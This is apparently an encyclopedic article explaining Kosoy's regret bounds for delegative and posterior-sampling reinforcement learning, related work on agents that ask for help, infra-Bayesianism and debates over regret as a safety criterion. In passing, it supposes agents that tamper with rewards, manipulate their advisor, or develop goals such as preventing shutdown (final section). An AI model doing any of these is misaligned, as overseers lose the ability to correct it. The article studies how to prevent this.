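With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 10 and a horizon of 10⁸ steps, Kosoy's formulas set η to about 0.013 and τ to 84. Her Corollary 1, which bounds the regret under each hypothesis, gives a normalised regret of about 1.3C. She does not specify C, and normalised regret can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.75. The Bayesian bound is ten times smaller, at 0.13C. Reducing the worst-case bound to 0.1C would require a horizon of about 3 × 10¹² steps.

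The proof is more informative about delegations, because it gives explicit constants for them. In the imaginary version of the problem, the agent delegates at most about 4,600 times on average, however long it runs.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes Kosoy's bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but that number appears in neither the theorem nor the corollary. The worst-case bound grows as N^(3/2), and N can be very large even in small problems. For example, if each of 20 states independently follows one of two possible rules, there are about a million combinations, so N is about a million. Ignoring the other factors, the bound is then below 1 only for horizons above roughly 10³⁶ steps.

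### Corrupt states and the advisor's limits

An agent that relies on rewards and advice might tamper with the reward signal or manipulate the advisor. In an October 2017 post, Kosoy calls a state corrupt if rewards and advice are no longer reliable there. She assumes that the agent starts in an uncorrupt state, that the advisor is sane in all such states and never risks leaving them, and that the agent loses practically no long-term value by staying in them. The hypotheses must also agree about the reward wherever they agree that the state is uncorrupt. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single inescapable state without reward. This makes corruption another trap, and the regret bound remains of order n^(3/4). *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, says that the protection from traps also covers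 harmful self-modification.

All of this depends on an advisor that never makes a fatal mistake. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans, and unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid them all. If the advisor has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking a fatal action, that action passes the test in step 3, and the agent may take it without asking. According to MIRI, Kosoy developed a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone.

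### Later work on asking for help

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues have since studied environments with irreversible mistakes under different assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the environment can have infinitely many states, and the agent may never see the same one twice. Suppose the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state. Under the main assumption, called local generalization, the result differs from that of the mentor's action in the agent's actual state by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two states. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions, and asks for help when it has made no earlier request in a state similar enough to support its prediction.

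The proof builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, in which the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe at every step about as reliably as the mentor does. The agent's extra risk over all T steps is of order T^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions of the state space. A catastrophe adds at most T to the regret, so regret is at most of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). The risk has to shrink as the horizon grows, as in Kosoy's reply about traps.

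With d = 1, the exponent is 3/4 for both regret and requests. Kosoy's regret exponent is also 3/4, but over 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants, this agent makes a million requests, compared with 100 for Kosoy's. With d = 10, both regret and requests reach about 43 million. However, the agent needs neither a Bayesian posterior nor any observation of rewards, and the mentor can make mistakes, even fatal ones. The guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally.

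Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which gives 0 reward, or follows an existing policy, which may lose any amount of reward. The policy works well for one familiar input, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that input. The agent tries the policy only within a region that grows slowly with T, and stops using it in any part where it finds from the data that the policy does harm.

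An agent in this setting needs some caution, because one that always tries the policy at the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input is at distance T from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because a safe test is impossible. Liaw and Plaut point out that their model contains no inescapable traps, since a longer horizon can make up for any single loss.

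The table compares the three approaches, leaving out logarithmic factors. T stands for the horizon n in Kosoy's case, and d is the number of dimensions of the states or inputs.

| Work | Source of safety | Benchmark | Regret | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Advisor that never enters traps | Best policy | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | Mentor and similarity between states | Mentor | T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) | T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) |
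| Liaw and Plaut | Option to abstain and gradually changing rewards | Best choice for each input | T^((d+1)/(d+2)), plus a term for very unfamiliar inputs | None |

The two approaches based on similarity require the agent to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls this unrealistic and describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. The agent could hand control to an expert, but several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does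 no harm in CoinRun.

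## Regret bounds in Kosoy's wider programme, from 2018

### A mathematical theory of agents

Delegative reinforcement learning is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Kosoy first set out in 2018. The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which researchers could use to model an AI design formally and prove that it is aligned in that model. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to cryptography, where a proof reduces the question of security to whether certain assumptions hold. An attacker can still break into a provably secure system if a user chooses a birthday as the password, so engineers would have to check the assumptions in the real system. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results extend to larger systems and new algorithms.

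Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, whose prior covers all computable environments and favours those with short descriptions. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected value averaged over the prior. But no computer can run it, and it lacks the guarantee for each environment that Kosoy wants from regret bounds. Such bounds would also show how much data an agent needs to learn a given fact, and so whether an AI could learn human values in a practical amount of time. She sees human abilities as a hint that such guarantees exist, because evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets.

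A regret bound limits lost reward, so it helps with safety only if the reward captures what people care about. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes one of Kosoy's proposals for achieving this in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). A human works on a task and regularly estimates the chances of success and failure. The AI learns to predict both the human's actions and these estimates. It might then draw five plans for the next hour from its model of the human's behaviour and carry out the one it expects the human to rate highest afterwards. If the human alone would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the AI's plan has at most a 5% chance, because at least one of the five plans would have to be disastrous. The AI takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. The argument requires a limit on the AI's prediction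 errors, which a bound from learning theory would supply.

### PSRL as a proof device

Bayesian regret compares a learner with the best policies, which do not depend on the learner, so the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest Bayesian regret. Any bound on the Bayesian regret of PSRL therefore also holds for the Bayes-optimal policy with the same prior.

PSRL is generally not Bayes-optimal. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the prior probability that the first action is the rewarded one is 0.9. If there is only one step, the Bayes-optimal policy takes the first action and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1. PSRL takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so its Bayesian regret is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. PSRL also never takes an action that is suboptimal under every hypothesis, even if that action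 would reveal which hypothesis is true. A Bayes-optimal agent takes such an action whenever the information is expected to increase later reward by more than the action gives up.

PSRL is useful in proofs because it is much simpler than a Bayes-optimal agent, which has to plan for how each action will change its beliefs. In suitable classes without traps, PSRL's normalised Bayesian regret goes to zero, so the gap between its average value and the highest possible average value also goes to zero. In this sense PSRL is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. With traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the problem is NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

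Kosoy also has a more general proposition about Bayes-optimal agents. Suppose some family of policies, one for each γ, learns a countable class of environments. Then a Bayes-optimal agent also learns the class, provided its prior gives every environment a positive probability.

The proof starts with a finite set of environments that holds 99% of the prior probability. The regret of the given policies goes to zero on all of them. The remaining environments add at most 0.01 to the average, because normalised regret is at most 1. The same argument works for any share below 100%, so the Bayesian regret of these policies goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal agent's Bayesian regret is no larger, so it goes to zero too. By the earlier step from Bayesian to worst-case regret, the agent's regret in an environment with prior probability p is at most 1/p times its Bayesian regret, so it also goes to zero.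 However, the proposition gives no rate of convergence that holds across all environments, and for an environment with prior probability 2⁻³⁰ the factor 1/p is about a billion.

### Measuring complexity by dimension and entropy

The 2013 bound for PSRL grows with the number of states, and Kosoy's bound for DRL grows with the number of hypotheses. Both numbers are enormous in realistic problems. For example, a world of 100 objects, each in one of ten possible conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ states. But if the objects follow a few simple rules, an agent should be able to learn those rules from far less data than these bounds suggest.

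Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, proved a bound for PSRL that takes such structure into account. The agent knows a class of functions that contains the true rewards and transitions. Up to logarithms and factors for noise and for the effect of prediction errors on future value, its Bayesian regret is of order √(d_K·d_E·T). The two dimensions measure different aspects of the class:

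- The Kolmogorov dimension d_K measures the size of the class. Let N(α) be the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within α. Then d_K is the limit of log N(α)/log(1/α) as α goes to 0 (or the upper limit, if the ratio does not settle). With k freely adjustable parameters, N(α) typically grows as (1/α)^k, so d_K = k.
- The eluder dimension d_E measures how often the class can surprise the learner. A new input is independent of earlier ones, at precision ε, if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on the new one. "Nearly" means that their squared differences add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, at some common precision no finer than a chosen limit. The theorem sets this limit at 1/T.

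For linear functions with p input features and n outputs, the eluder dimension d_E is of order np up to logarithms, regardless of the number of states. But some simple classes have a high d_E. Suppose a function equals 1 at one unknown point out of 1,000 and 0 at the rest. Seeing a 0 at one point rules out only that point, so d_E is 999.

These dimensions depend on which hypotheses the prior allows, but not on their probabilities. Kosoy (2018) argued in *Entropic Regret I* that an intelligent agent should expect patterns and therefore give simple hypotheses more weight. Her bound for deterministic MDPs replaces d_K with the entropy of the prior. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. If one hypothesis has probability 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the entropy is about 0.19.

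The bound also depends on what Kosoy calls the prediction dimension, roughly the largest number of observations that the agent could not have predicted from the earlier ones. In one of her examples, the environment is a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. A 10 × 10 grid of black and white cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states. But if each cell's next colour depends only on the 3 × 3 block around it, the rule has 512 cases for each action, so its transitions can surprise the agent at most 512 times per action.

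The proof applies the information-gain method from DRL to posterior sampling. If the environment resets after each episode, normalised regret is of order (1−γ)^(1/2). Without resets, and assuming no traps, it is of order (1−γ)^(1/3), which gives a total regret of order n^(2/3) for horizon n. Kosoy's attempts to extend the method to random transitions led to weaker rates, so she turned to the technique of Osband and Van Roy.

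With that technique she proved a bound for PSRL in stochastic MDPs without resets. Normalised Bayesian regret is of order √((1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ))), or √(n ln n) in total over a horizon of n steps. Ignoring all other factors, total regret over 10,000 steps is about 300, compared with 1,000 at the rate she had proved for DRL. The constant contains close variants of d_K and d_E. It also contains a third dimension, which measures how many ways the predictions for a single state and action can vary, and the bias span, which is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a worse state. The entropy of the prior no longer appears in the bound.

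The new theorem depends on a strong assumption about traps, that under every hypothesis all states have the same long-term value. Suppose every action in the starting state leads, with equal probability, to a state with reward 1 forever or to one with reward 0 forever. No action lowers the expected long-term value from 1/2, so this environment has no traps in the sense used for DRL. But the agent can still lose value by bad luck, which the new theorem's assumption rules out.

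The bound is also of little use for the grid example in its original form, because so many cells can change at once that the third dimension is exponentially large. Kosoy later noted that dividing each step into smaller steps that each determine one cell avoids this. She planned to extend the bound to DRL, but neither her 2023 overview nor her later list of new results includes such an extension.

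### Rewards the agent cannot see

In all these results, the agent either observes its rewards or knows the reward in each state. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers agents with goals they cannot observe directly. For example, a person in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa usually doesn't see the result.

Some such problems are impossible to learn even without traps. Suppose that one of two actions always leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. The agent can switch at any time, but the two states look identical and it never sees the reward. It therefore cannot learn which action is the good one, and if each is equally likely to be, its normalised Bayesian regret stays near 1/2.

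Kosoy solves this by letting rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. She proves that, under a continuity condition, every such reward function has an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. In one of her examples, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

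The resulting bound on normalised regret is of order ((1−γ) ln(1/(1−γ)))^(1/3), or about n^(2/3) in total. The exponent can be roughly derived as follows. If the agent uses k steps for experiments, its estimates are off by about 1/√k, so it loses about n/√k over the horizon. Total regret is then about k + n/√k, which is smallest when k is of order n^(2/3). The leading term uses the same kinds of dimension as the bound with visible rewards, but applies them to the class of possible reward functions. It also contains the bias span and the average duration of an experiment. The dimensions of the transition probabilities appear only in a term that grows more slowly with n. Kosoy warns that this term may still matter in practice, because those dimensions can be very large.

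### Password games

Even in environments without traps, regret cannot always be bounded by an expression that is polynomial in the environment's description length and diameter and sublinear in T. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a counterexample in which the agent enters a password one bit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the beginning, while the right one leads to a state where it can collect a reward of 1 at every step.

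A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe, and an agent that knows it can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords. After a million steps, the agent has tried 50,000 of them, or less than 5%, and has most likely earned nothing. On average it needs about 10.5 million steps to find the right one. Each extra bit roughly doubles this time but lengthens the description by only one bit, so no bound of the desired form can hold. Bounds based on the eluder dimension remain valid, but that dimension grows exponentially with the length of the password.

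Ordinary regret compares the agent with a policy that already has the password. Kosoy's proposed remedy is to merge the hypotheses for the different passwords into a single hypothesis under which the password is random. The comparison policy then has to guess too, so the Bayes-optimal agent has zero regret, although its behaviour is unchanged.

The same change can make a trap disappear. If a coin toss within the environment decides which of two buttons is fatal, there is only one hypothesis, and pressing either button is optimal. Regret therefore depends on which facts one expects the agent to learn. Kosoy suggests choosing these facts with a measure from algorithmic information theory that separates the structured part of a description from the random part. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound based on this idea but has not yet proved one.

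### Environments outside the hypothesis class

All the bounds for PSRL and DRL assume realizability, but no agent can have an exact model of a world that contains the agent itself. Other agents cause a similar problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same with Alice, the simulation never ends.

One response is to accept some permanent loss. The regret bound would then be a sublinear term plus T times the distance between the true environment and the closest hypothesis. If that distance is 0.01, the agent might lose 0.01 per step forever.

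Starting in 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed another response, infra-Bayesianism. In this framework, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some parts of the world and leave others unspecified. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, action A's probability of success can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 and may change unpredictably from step to step, while action B always succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent prefers B, because A's probability of success could be as low as 0.6.

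Infra-Bayesian regret compares the learner with the best guaranteed value, here 0.7 per step. The true environment only has to be consistent with the set, which is a much weaker requirement than realizability, but the guarantee is weaker too. If a's true success probability is always 0.9, an agent that keeps choosing b loses 0.2 per step compared with the best policy, but has no infra-Bayesian regret. A hypothesis that allows every distribution guarantees nothing. The argument about Bayes-optimal policies also applies, since Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimality both have infra-Bayesian versions.

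The first regret bounds for this setting covered simple cases, such as the infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits that Kosoy analysed in 2024. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) then developed a general theory based on the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from earlier work on regret. Like Russo and Van Roy's information ratio, it relates the reward an agent may lose to how much the agent can learn.

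To define the coefficient, suppose the learner has an estimate of the true model and chooses a probability for each action. An opponent then picks models to maximize the learner's loss, but the models' predictions may differ from the estimate's by at most ε² on average, measured by a squared distance between distributions. The coefficient is this maximum loss when the learner chooses the probabilities that make it smallest. If the coefficient is small, a large loss is possible only when the estimate is clearly wrong, and the learner's observations will then tend to correct the estimate.

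In an earlier version, models beyond the limit did not count at all. Appel and Kosoy use a softer limit, under which a model at a distance of 2ε² can still have a weight of one half, so half of its regret counts. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but together they determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation the learning takes. The theory is designed for repeated decisions or episodes, so it does not solve the problem of traps. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for infra-Bayesian agents in the worst case, which is the criterion they optimise.

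### The dispute over regret as a criterion

Some researchers doubt that low regret is the right goal. In a discussion of the 2018 agenda, Kosoy asked which assumption should exclude unlearnable pairs of environments, such as two that differ only in which action is fatal. A commenter replied that none should, arguing that asymptotic optimality suits limited optimisation problems but not decisions about the future of civilisation. The commenter thought an AI should instead have a well-chosen prior and maximise expected utility, as AIXI does, without any guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments.

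Kosoy answered that approximating Bayes-optimality seemed feasible only for certain learnable classes, such as those where PSRL works. She had no proof at the time, but the NP-hardness result in her 2023 overview supports her claim. The result also applies to her own programme, which has to deal with the same traps.

Her other reply was that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world. A Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly there. For example, if the agent finds it plausible enough that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and never learn that this is false. The commenter responded that evolution had tried many priors and kept those that worked, but agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works well in this universe needs an explanation. Kosoy allowed that one could drop regret bounds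 from the definition of intelligence and still use them to guarantee that an AI learns human knowledge and values.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kosoy made the stronger claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm that deserves to be called reasonable must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She believes that this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. Without the word "natural", the claim would be trivial, because any policy is optimal for a prior that contains only an environment that rewards exactly that policy. Until someone identifies the prior for deep learning, the claim gives no bound for any existing system.

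Byrnes has a different doubt. He suspects that an AI able to invent new concepts at a human level must search for ideas in a goal-directed way, and that this search may develop goals of its own, such as preventing people from switching the AI off. In Kosoy's approach, a regret bound would rule this out indirectly, since an AI that pursued the wrong goal would score badly on the intended one. Byrnes accepts that proving such a bound would be enough, but he expects that for algorithms this capable, either no bound is provable or the proof will have to deal explicitly with how the AI's goals form.
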